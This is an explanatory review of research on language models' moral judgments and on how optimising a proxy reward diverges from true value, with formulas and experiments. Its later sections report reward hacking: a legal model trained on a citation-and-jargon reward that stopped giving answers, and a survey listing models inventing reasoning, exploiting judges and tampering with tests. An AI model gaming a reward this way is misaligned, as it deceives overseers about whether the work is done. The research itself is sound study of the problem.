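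Models and people sometimes agree on a moral judgment but disagree about what should follow from it. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) describes two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom has drunk heavily, used drugs, smoked or eaten badly. On a five-point scale, people rated that patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.42 on average, and 12 models in 19 configurations rated it at 4.43. Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models overwhelmingly chose at random and described deciding by behaviour as unfair. When models reasoned at length before answering, most of them assigned more responsibility, as people did, but their choices moved no closer to people's.

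The models fail to predict people's judgments here, but their own judgments may not be morally wrong. Hosseini and colleagues cite ethical frameworks for sharing out scarce treatment that stress principles including maximising benefit, treating people equally and putting the worst off first. Many people who would penalise the drinker might, on reflection, agree that a hospital shouldn't punish patients. In that case, the models would be closer to people's values than people's own judgments are. If they would not agree, the models are applying a principle that most of the public rejects. Comparing ratings cannot show which is true.

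### What changes a judgment

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models on dilemmas in which they could keep a moral rule or break it, such as by killing a gang leader to save hostages. Sauter and Schirmer wrote up to three variations of each dilemma, changing as little of the text as possible. One spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, one described the victims' suffering vividly, and one replaced strangers with the decision-maker's family. The researchers measured how much more often each model broke the rule in the variation than in the original. For example, a model that chooses to kill the leader in 20 per cent of its answers when the hostages are strangers, and in 32 per cent when they are family, has a shift of 12 percentage points.

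Nearly all the models shifted towards breaking the rule, most by 5 to 15 points. The 132 people who answered a survey on 20 of the dilemmas also shifted that way, but they responded most to family ties (12.2 points), then to suffering (10.5) and least to the benefit (8.3). The benefit had the largest effect on most models.

A model could agree with people on the original dilemmas but shift its judgments differently when the dilemmas were varied. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65 per cent of the originals, the highest figure among the best models from six providers, while OpenHermes-2.5, a small open model, agreed on only 35 per cent. But OpenHermes's shifts correlated more strongly with people's when the variation spelled out the benefit (a rank correlation of 0.52, against 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini) or described suffering (0.61 against 0.50). GPT-4o-mini's shifts correlated more strongly when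 the variation involved family ties (0.28 against 0.18).

Each of these correlations rests on at most 20 dilemmas, so a value below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance, and the ranking of models is shaky. There is stronger evidence that a good score on the original dilemmas did not guarantee that a model would predict the shifts well. A developer who wants a model to predict how people will judge new circumstances has to test it directly on changes of circumstance.

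### Influences that should not matter

Other experiments change something that has no bearing on right and wrong. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. People tend to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than harm caused by failing to act, which psychologists call omission bias. The models showed a stronger omission bias than people did. They were also more altruistic in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good.

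Most of the models also preferred to answer "no", a bias that the researchers did not find in people. A model might say "no" when asked whether to report a friend and "no" again when asked whether to keep quiet, so its advice depended on the wording of the question. In a later study, Cheung and colleagues adapted everyday dilemmas from Reddit and asked about both doing something and not doing it. 404 Media reports that people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points between "yes" and "no", while four models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points. Cheung and colleagues also compared models before and after the extra training that turns them into chatbots, and found that this training probably caused both biases. A model that predicted people's judgments accurately would copy their omission bias, but these models exaggerated it and also favored "no".

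An early version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, which are no longer current. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, studied the problem again in ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, using 1.35 million answers to twenty dilemmas. A yes/no question usually ties each verdict to a particular word in a particular position, so a "no" may reflect a judgment against the act, a bias toward the word, or a bias toward whichever option is printed second. To distinguish these, Huang separately varied the direction of the question, the order of the options and their labels.

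The largest apparent biases towards "yes" or "no" came almost entirely from the word and its position. In several of the newest models, reversing the question made almost no difference, which would pass an ordinary check, but Huang's design still revealed a strong pull towards a particular verdict. When the models answered in their own words and a second model recorded the decision, the results agreed well with a separate graded measure of their views (a median correlation of 0.87). The format of a question can therefore distort a test of moral judgment, and some reports of bias or agreement may reflect the format. Oh and Demberg (2025) had already found, in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, that renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers.

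Feelings mentioned in a description can also change a model's moral judgment. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added phrases such as "Feeling joy" or "Feeling remorse" to 4,678 contested situations from Social Chemistry, one of the sources of Delphi's data, without changing the act. Seven models rated each version from 1 to 7. Positive emotions mostly raised the ratings and negative ones mostly lowered them. The average changes were +1.21 for positive emotions and −1.15 for negative ones in Qwen-3-8B, a small model, but only +0.12 and −0.24 in the much more capable GPT-5.1.

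The researchers repeated the test on the justice part of the ETHICS dataset, where small edits turn a reasonable claim into an unreasonable one. For example, someone can reasonably expect their boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is their anniversary, but not because they cheated on him. Adding a negative emotion made a small Llama model rate the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in 20 per cent of the groups, compared with 3 or 4 per cent for GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash. This also suggests that newer models usually notice a small edit that changes the meaning, whereas GPT-4o-mini often missed such edits in the reworded scenarios.

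Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not show these shifts, but they asked only four annotators, who rated 100 situations. Their average rating was 3.82 for the original situations, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one. One annotator's ratings followed the same pattern as the models', and another's rose by 0.85 for negative emotions. Feelings may also sometimes matter to a moral judgment. Models rated acts more leniently when the narrator felt remorse, and many people would do the same.

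### Moral content or the word "morally"

Researchers can also examine the parts of a model that produce a moral verdict. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, studied 14 fairly small models whose internals can be inspected. Earlier studies had labelled some components as moral because they affected how a model completed prompts such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". But such a component might respond to moral content, to any judgment of conduct, or merely to the word "morally".

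To separate these possibilities, Liga and colleagues wrote 227 pairs of short phrases that differed in one to three words or word fragments. Some pairs differed morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others differed in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence, or only in how good a thing was, without involving anyone's conduct. Five people who did not know the researchers' categories checked the pairs. The researchers showed each pair to the models with and without the word "morally". They then studied individual *attention heads*, which are components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They copied each head's output from one version of a pair into the other and measured how much the answer changed.

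The attention heads that moved the moral answers mattered about as much for other judgments of conduct, so the models judge a theft and a rude remark with largely the same components. The heads' share of the total effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on the other conduct pairs, was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it. Removing these heads also cut the models' preference for acceptable over unacceptable behaviour by 37 to 39 per cent on 400 ETHICS scenarios, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for ten random heads.

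Liga and colleagues also examined *features*, recurring patterns that a second network learns to identify in a model's internal numbers. The features that had seemed moral responded mostly to the word "morally" or "ethically" at the end of the prompt. Someone using such a feature to check whether a model is weighing a moral question might be detecting those words instead.

The models may still have a concept of morality. When Liga and colleagues asked what kind of matter a pair was, the models gave the highest probability to the human raters' category in 81 to 92 per cent of cases. Removing the internal information about the category also weakened the moral preference by 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the eight models. Psychologists have long disputed whether moral judgment in people is a separate ability or one use of a general ability to evaluate conduct, so the shared components are not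 evidence that the models' judgments are fake. These components may be relevant to Delphi's tendency to call odd but harmless behaviour wrong, although nobody has made the same measurements on Delphi.

### The case that models reason better than they score

The most detailed reply to the critics is *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026), a collection of dilemmas for judging how a model reasons as well as what it decides. For each dilemma, professional philosophers wrote a *rubric* of about 10 to 30 criteria that a good answer should meet, and a language model checks whether an answer meets each one. Strong models scored only about 60 to 75 per cent.

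Zhu and Lazar (2026) object in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the models and philosophers had faced different tasks. The philosophers had listed everything worth considering, while the models had written essays, and a good essay does not mention everything. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, and the automatic judge checked how much of each philosopher's rubric appeared in the model's. The table gives the results as percentages.

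| Model | Score of its essay | Philosophers' criteria covered by its rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

The models could identify most of the considerations missing from their essays, and they also listed some that the philosophers had missed. Zhu and Lazar compared the two on the 100 dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have contributed the most points of their own, a choice that favoured the philosophers. Eleven models still added 5,748 unmatched criteria in total, compared with 2,542 from the philosophers.

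Most of the models' advantage is in advice about how to reason, such as connecting an argument to its conclusion or admitting uncertainty. The counts were close in the categories for consequences, duties and roles, where the models added 1,448 criteria and the philosophers 1,330. The philosophers more often mentioned what a choice would do to someone's career or to an institution. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some would not count advice about reasoning as a moral consideration.

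The researchers then found 5,181 pairs of rubric criteria in which a philosopher and a model had made the same or nearly the same point, and checked both versions against the same essay. The essays met the model's version 89.4 per cent of the time and the philosopher's version 81.4 per cent of the time. The philosophers often combined several requirements in one criterion, for example that an option be both "suitable and humane", although MoReBench's instructions were to address one aspect at a time.

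The instructions also called for criteria that reflect what most good answers would include, without favouring one line of argument. GPT-5.4 reviewed all 11,450 criteria against this rule and proposed changes, which Gemini 3.1 Pro checked. The two models rewrote 44 per cent of the criteria. When the original essays were scored again, the average for 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and every model gained between 16.8 and 20.8 points. Scores on the unchanged criteria hardly moved.

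This is strong evidence that the original scores understated the models' reasoning, since an essay could score 70 just for lacking a phrase that a criterion required. The new score of 89.3 is harder to interpret because more general criteria are easier to meet. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, above the larger Claude Sonnet 4 at 84.2. Either moral reasoning of this kind needs little capability, or the revised test no longer separates good reasoning from adequate reasoning. The coverage results raise a similar question, since the similarly small LLaMA 3.2 3B covered 81.2 per cent of the philosophers' points. Language models also wrote, revised and judged much of the material, and a model may recognise a point more easily in another model's wording.

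No one asked philosophers to write essays under the same conditions either, so, as Zhu and Lazar note, a score of 60 per cent cannot be compared with a person's. They limit their claim to structured dilemmas that explicitly ask for moral analysis, and accept that a model could write an excellent rubric and still be misled by irrelevant framing or miss what matters in a messier situation. Their results are compatible with those on prisoners, whistleblowers and family ties, because a model can identify the relevant considerations without giving each one the weight that people give it.

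### Performance and competence

Researchers disagree partly about what these tests should establish. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. They want evaluators to test for competence, arguing that it matters for predicting what a model will do in future, deciding how far the public should trust it, and judging whether to call it a moral agent of any kind. The UAB Reporter gives the example of a model used to allocate organ transplants. A hospital would need to know how the model would treat patients unlike those in the test.

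Haas and colleagues recommend both adversarial tests, designed to expose a model's failures, and confirmatory tests, designed to find evidence of competence. The reworded scenarios are close to an adversarial test, since a model that had only learned familiar sentences would fail them. The rubrics are closer to a confirmatory one. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, also doubt that existing evaluations test the reasoning that advisers and autonomous systems need. Seth Lazar also co-wrote the defence of the models' reasoning, so the two positions are not held by opposing groups. Zhu and Lazar say their results do not settle whether models reach their judgments for the right sort of reasons.

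One point of dispute is whether a model should have to find the relevant considerations unprompted. Zhu and Lazar have shown that models can list them on request. But a person who asks a chatbot whether to move a parent into a care home usually does not request a list and may not know which considerations are missing, so what the model includes unprompted matters more to them than what it could have listed. Developers have more reason for hope, because better instructions may be enough to bring out knowledge the model already has.

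The benchmark is also in dispute. Schröder and colleagues, and Wu and Dreher, ask whether models can stand in for people in experiments, and for that purpose any difference from people's judgments is an error. Moral competence is a different standard. Sharing the public's omission bias would make a model better at predicting people's judgments without making its own judgments any better. A model that refuses to punish the drinker may be responding to a morally relevant consideration that most people neglect.

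It is also hard to find out which considerations a model's answer depends on. Wu and Dreher point out that the reasons a model gives may not be what shaped its answer. Consistent with this, when Madur switched on extended reasoning, the five models changed the ethical theory they cited in 9 to 19 per cent of the scenarios but changed their verdict in only 1 to 9 per cent. People may have the same problem. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that moral judgments come mainly from quick intuitions and that people find most of their reasons afterwards. If he is right, many human judgments would also fail a strict test of competence, including some that models learn from.

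## How selecting by a proxy widens the gap

In these tests, a model's ratings did not affect which cases it rated. When software uses the ratings to choose among options, the model has often overrated the chosen option, and the overestimate tends to grow with the number of options.

### Picking the best of many

Suppose a woman asks an online advice service whether to tell her brother that his wife is having an affair. A language model drafts several replies, a predictor of moral judgments rates each one, and the service sends her the reply with the highest rating. Let V be the true value of a reply, meaning how good it is by her own values, and let X be the predictor's error. The rating is

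U = V + X

Suppose the average draft has a V of zero, so a positive V means better than average. Suppose also that V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. Independence means that knowing how good a draft is doesn't help predict the error in its rating. Over all drafts, the errors average zero, and about two-thirds of them fall between −1 and 1.

If the service sends a draft at random, its expected value and expected error are both zero. If it picks the highest-rated of 10, both go up. The largest of 10 draws from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 averages about 1.54. Value and error are independent and each has a variance of 1, so the ratings have a variance of 2 and the top rating averages 1.54 × √2, or about 2.18. Because value and error have the same variance, each contributes half of that. The table gives the same calculation for 1,000 drafts,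 and the last column shows what the service would achieve if it could see V directly.

| Drafts | Rating of the chosen reply | Its true value | Its error | True value of the best draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The woman is better off with the draft chosen from 1,000 than with the one chosen from 10. But the gap between the rating and the true value also grows, from 1.09 to 2.29, even though the predictor is the same. If the service measured its success by the ratings, the result would be twice the true value.

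Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a general rule for this case. In the notation used here, a reply with rating u has an expected true value of

u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

where Var is the variance. If better training cuts the variance of the error to 0.25, value makes up 80 per cent of the rating, and the best of 1,000 drafts has about 2.90 of value and 0.72 of error. A better predictor therefore narrows the gap without closing it.

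By the same rule, multiplying each rating by 0.8 corrects the forecast. The drafts stay in the same order, so the service would still send the same reply. The correction changes the choice only when some ratings are less reliable than others. For example, a draft rated 3 with an error variance of 4 has an expected value of 0.6, while a draft rated 2 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected value of 1.6.

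### Four ways a proxy can fail

Goodhart's law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them for control. The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four kinds of Goodhart effect. The definitions in the table follow the summary in *Embedded Agency* (2019) and the discussion by Gao and colleagues.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
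|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses high errors | The best-rated of 1,000 drafts is overrated |
| Extremal | Selection reaches cases where the usual link between proxy and target no longer holds | Longer replies are usually better, but a 40-page reply is not |
| Causal | Proxy and target share a cause, so raising the proxy directly does nothing for the target | Well-informed replies tend to be longer, but padding a reply does not make it better informed |
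| Adversarial | Somebody with a different goal manipulates the proxy | A care home manager forges the bathing log |

The calculation for the advice service involves only the regressional kind. *Embedded Agency* treats this as the easiest kind to handle, since a statistical correction like the one above can allow for it. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate because the change can be sudden. A test in which every draft fits on one page won't reveal problems with 40-page replies.

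When the errors are normal and independent, harder selection never makes the chosen reply worse on average. If researchers see the true value level off or fall as the ratings rise, one of these assumptions must be wrong.

### When extreme errors are common

The assumption of normal errors matters because it makes very large errors almost impossible. With a variance of 1, the chance of an error above 10 is about 1 in 10²³. Other distributions, such as those of financial returns, have *heavy tails*, which means that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

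Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what happens when a system accepts only options that score above a threshold t, and the threshold keeps rising. Suppose that value and error are independent, that the error has a heavy tail, and that the tail of the true value is sufficiently lighter. They prove that

E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

The left side is the average true value of the options that pass, and the right side is the average over all options. With a high enough threshold, the options that pass are no better on average than the full set.

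The advice service example shows why. If the true values stay normal but the errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, about one error in 940 exceeds 10, while only about one true value in 10²³ does. Nearly every rating above 10 therefore comes from a very large error, which can occur for a reply of any quality. The average true value is about 0.3 for replies rated above 10 and only 0.03 for replies rated above 100. With the normal errors used earlier, these averages would be about 5 and 50.

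Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, but the name overstates the result. The woman gets a reply that is no better than an average draft, not a harmful one. By contrast, they also prove that when errors have sufficiently light tails, as normal errors do, the average true value of the chosen options grows without limit as the threshold rises, provided there is no upper limit to how good an option can be.

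Heavy tails can also make a common safeguard fail. When developers train a language model against a reward model, they often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero when both models give every answer with the same probability and grows as the probabilities differ. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the rewards have heavy tails, a model can have an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original. It behaves like the original almost all the time but occasionally gives an answer with an enormous reward. If one answer in 1,000 received a reward of 10,000, the average would rise by 10 even if the other 999 were no better. The proof shows that such a model exists, but training might not find it.

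Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models to see whether their scores have heavy tails. The larger model's scores for 16,000 chatbot-written texts looked roughly normal, but its scores for 30,000 strings of random text were harder to classify. They also searched for strings with exceptionally high scores. A chatbot that gave the highest-scoring one in 1 per cent of its answers would have moved far from its original behaviour but gained less than 0.03 in average reward. This suggests light tails, though the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

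### Why independent errors are unlikely

The results about thresholds also assume that value and error are independent, which Kwa and colleagues concede seems false in practice. The assumption is especially doubtful for a predictor of moral judgments. Suppose that people tend to overrate replies that tell the reader she has done nothing wrong. Flattery inflates the ratings of these replies and often makes them bad advice, so searching for high ratings finds replies that are worse than an average draft. If errors were independent of value, selection might gain nothing, but it would not do worse than choosing at random.

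Selecting by a proxy can work poorly when the spread of its errors depends on an option's true value, even if the errors average zero at every true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values are normal with a variance of 1. Options with a true value between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all other options, including the best, have no error. A rating of 10 then almost certainly belongs to a mediocre option with an error of at least 9, because a true value of 10 is far rarer than such an error. However high the threshold, the average true value of the chosen options stays below 1. If every option had errors with a variance of 4, that average would keep rising with the threshold, so removing the errors from the best options makes selection less useful at high thresholds.

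*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also finds only a weak effect when the error is normally distributed. But if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, higher ratings among the top-rated options tend to go with lower true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalizes the problem without assuming that the error is independent of the goal.

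### When the proxy leaves something out

A proxy that omits something people value creates a more systematic link between score and harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) illustrates this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the sum of the squares of the four quantities cannot exceed 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise revenue plus engagement.

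The table follows one possible path, on which none of the four can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, raising the proxy from 6 to 10 also raises the true value from 18 to 20, the highest possible total. Beyond that point, any further gain in revenue and engagement causes a larger loss in diversity and well-being. The proxy keeps rising, but the true value ends up lower than at the start.

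Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever this kind of optimisation settles on a final state, everything the proxy omits is at its minimum. If diversity were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed space to raise revenue. They also give conditions under which the true value eventually falls without limit. Something the proxy omits must be able to get bad enough, and, roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must always make it either impossible or undesirable.

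The model assumes that resources are fixed and that getting more of anything valuable always uses some of them. It doesn't cover a technical advance that improves everything at once. The result applies best when people are dividing up something scarce, such as attention, money or hospital beds.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) argues that the condition does not capture the problem well. Neth considers a world with two good things, happiness and beauty, and a proxy that counts only happiness. If both start at 2, maximising happiness drives beauty to zero and raises happiness to about 4.25, so the total increases from 4 to 4.25. The condition holds, yet optimisation has improved matters because beauty could not fall below zero. The condition is also too demanding, since it rules out any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can be, and a proxy can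 clearly fail even on such a view.

Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires every best possible state to have at least one omitted thing above its minimum. If this holds, maximising the proxy never reaches a best state, though it may still improve on the present. *Actual Balance* is stronger. It requires that some omitted thing is above its minimum now, and that every possible state with that thing at its minimum is worse than the present. If this holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

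The recommendation system meets the stronger condition, because with no diversity the other three could add up to at most 17.3, which is less than the 18 at the start. The condition needs only a ranking of states, not exact numbers for how good each one is. This makes it easier to apply to ethics, where many people doubt that values have exact sizes. It does assume that the present is fairly well balanced, which someone who thinks the present is terrible may not accept. Like the earlier result, it describes where optimisation ends up, not how soon it gets there.

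Neth also suggests measuring how much value is lost by using a proxy. In the example, maximising the proxy leaves the total about 5.9 points below the best possible state and about 3.9 below the start. If the designers could measure all four things at a loss of less than 5.9 points, they would do better to measure them and drop the proxy.

### Changing the proxy along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that designers can avoid much of this loss by revising the proxy as circumstances change. The method relies on the *sensitivity* of each thing people value, which is how much the true value changes relative to the resources used:

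sensitivity of i = (∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i)

Here s_i is the amount of thing i, U is the true value and C is the use of resources. In the example, one more unit of thing i adds 1 to the true value and uses 2s_i of the resources, so thing i has a sensitivity of 1/(2s_i). At the start, revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 1/6, while diversity and well-being have 1/12, so the designers were right to count revenue and engagement at first. Midway, all four have a sensitivity of 1/10. If the system goes further, diversity and well-being become more sensitive, and the designers should count them instead.

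If the proxy counts the most sensitive things and the system wastes nothing, any small step that raises the proxy also raises the true value. Designers can string together many such steps if they update the proxy often enough compared with how fast the system changes the world. If the system can be wasteful, it might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and in the worst case the only safe course is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the process reaches the best possible state if, at each step, the proxy counts the most and least sensitive things and the system holds everything else constant.

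Neth objects that this requires designers to measure what they used a proxy to avoid measuring. At every step, they would need to know how much diversity and well-being there is, and how much each matters. He prefers a more modest approach in which people stop when they notice that things are getting worse, then look for a better proxy. They would need to know only whether the true value is rising or falling, though even that can be hard because harm may appear late or have other causes.

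### How researchers measured the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured how far selection helps before it starts to do harm. They used models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, which are now obsolete, so the exact figures are of historical interest. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label the better answer in each pair. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers to score well on a smaller model and checked the results with the gold model.

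They applied optimisation pressure either through reinforcement learning or through *best-of-n* sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, as in the advice service. The researchers measured the pressure by the KL divergence from the original language model, which for best-of-n is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is about 1.4 for 10 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold judge's scores:

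best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The original model scores zero, α controls the early gains, and β controls how strongly losses build up. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, with a score of 1.25, and the service would reach it by choosing among about 1,400 answers. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Gao and colleagues warn that this second formula probably fails for very small d, because its slope grows without limit as d approaches zero.

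The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. Predicting new results is a better test of a formula than fitting it to existing ones. OpenAI also reported that, on tasks such as summarising text, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 before the true objective began to fall.

Larger reward models did better. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could keep α constant, and β fell as the reward model grew, so the losses built up more slowly. More data raised the gold scores and reduced the decline, but a reward model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same ones for four passes did not.

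Two other results were less expected. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Adding a penalty on KL divergence raised the proxy score at any given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues cautioned that this might depend on their settings.

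Gao and colleagues associate α partly with regressional effects and β mostly with extremal ones. They prove that if errors are independent and normal, the gold score always rises with the proxy score. The measured gold score eventually fell, so such errors cannot fully explain the result. Kwa and colleagues, who had found light tails in other reward models, think the most likely explanation is that value and error were not independent.

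The formula for reinforcement learning also predicts a benefit from fresh data. If developers train a new reward model on new comparisons at k points along the way, the final gold score rises by

βd log k

This assumes that α and β stay the same each time and that the distances can be added together. Gao and colleagues did not test it. Like the result on revising a proxy, it implies that many short stretches of optimisation are safer than one long one.

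The experiment measures how far a small model's scores drift from a larger model's judgments. The researchers acknowledge that it does not measure the further gap between people's judgments and their values.

### How much data supports how much selection

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They describe post-training as a choice among many answers whose true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, using only noisy comparisons. This is close to the advice service's problem. If a dataset has M comparisons and the KL divergence may not exceed K, they prove that the average gain cannot be larger than

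σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. Allowing K to grow far beyond log(pM) adds nothing to this limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

Because of the logarithm, extra data helps less than one might expect. If every answer were relevant (p = 1), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the limit by only about 37 per cent.

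To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and trained smaller ones, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on its choices. They varied the number of training comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and, for each number, found the amount of best-of-n selection that gave the highest gold score. With the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this amount, while M itself explained 57.1 per cent. A plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, so the exact shape remains uncertain. The pattern persisted when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, though the fit was slightly worse.

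The gold judge is still an AI model, so the formula has yet to be tested with human preferences. The formula also limits how much people can gain, but not how much they can lose. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses a similar model of selection to study losses. As Aouad and colleagues describe it, an agent that pursues a goal over a very large set of outcomes is highly likely to perform catastrophically.

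Training a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4 as the gold judge. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

### A legal model that stopped answering

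Sahoo and Shenk (2026) give a clear example in *Better Call Reward*. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, on 16 kinds of yes/no legal question. The reward came from a formula that counted case citations, legal jargon terms and total words, and ignored whether the answer was right. They separately recorded a true score of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none.

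The proxy score rose from about −0.5 to 1.7 during training, while the true score stayed close to zero. Over the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true score 0.03. The model was right on half of the 320 test questions before training and on only 7.2 per cent afterwards. The averages do not show this collapse because the model's initial accuracy already gave it a low true score.

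After training, the model mostly stopped giving answers. The share of its replies that contained a properly formatted yes or no fell from 90 per cent to 10.9 per cent. When it did answer, it was right 65.7 per cent of the time, up from 55.6 per cent before training, but the higher figure is based on only about 35 answers. Sahoo and Shenk had limited replies to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), although the formula kept rewarding length beyond what that limit allowed. The average reply grew from 107 to 193 words, and many reached the limit before the line where the answer should have been. The researchers cannot yet tell whether the model learned to avoid committing to an answer or ran out of space.

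The formula is far cruder than a reward model trained on human comparisons, so the experiment is weak evidence of how quickly a good predictor of moral judgments would fail. It does show how a search can find an omission the designers overlooked. A reader who judged the replies by their citations and vocabulary would have thought the model was improving. The true score also understated the damage, because it rated a missing answer above a wrong one.

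### Reward hacking as compression

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers a general explanation for failures like this, called the *Proxy Compression Hypothesis*. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the designers wanted, and the paper attributes it to three causes. First, training compresses many human concerns, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, into one score, so different answers can receive the same score. A flawed judge may rate an invented proof as highly as a sound one. Second, optimisation favours whichever high-scoring answers are easiest to produce. Third, the model and its evaluator may adapt to each other during training in ways that preserve the evaluator's blind spots.

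The survey sorts the resulting behaviour into four levels. Models may exaggerate surface features such as length or agreement with the user, invent reasoning that leads to an acceptable answer, exploit a judge's biases, or tamper with the tests and tools that produce the score. The last two resemble the adversarial kind of Goodhart effect. In 2022, Gao and colleagues left out that kind because their models were too weak for it, and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models became strong enough.

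This hypothesis mostly combines the other results. Compression leaves things out, and Gao and colleagues measured the effect of optimisation. The third part is a useful warning about updating a proxy. New comparisons help if they reveal something the old proxy missed, but if they come from the same kind of judge with the same blind spots, retraining can make the mistake more stable. The hypothesis is harder to test than the fitted curves because it doesn't predict how large the gap will be in a particular case.

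### When a proxy stays safe

A proxy can remain useful under heavy selection if its errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the true value. The service could then choose among any number of drafts and would only need to discount the winner's rating. Random slips by individual raters come close to meeting these conditions, but a shared liking for flattery does not.

When the errors are less well behaved, limiting selection helps. A choice among 10 ordinary drafts mostly stays within the range of answers the predictor learned from, while a long search may find answers unlike any of them. Aouad and colleagues' result suggests, as a rough guide, that the limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The amount of evidence is therefore a better basis for deciding how hard to optimise than the predictor's average accuracy on ordinary cases.

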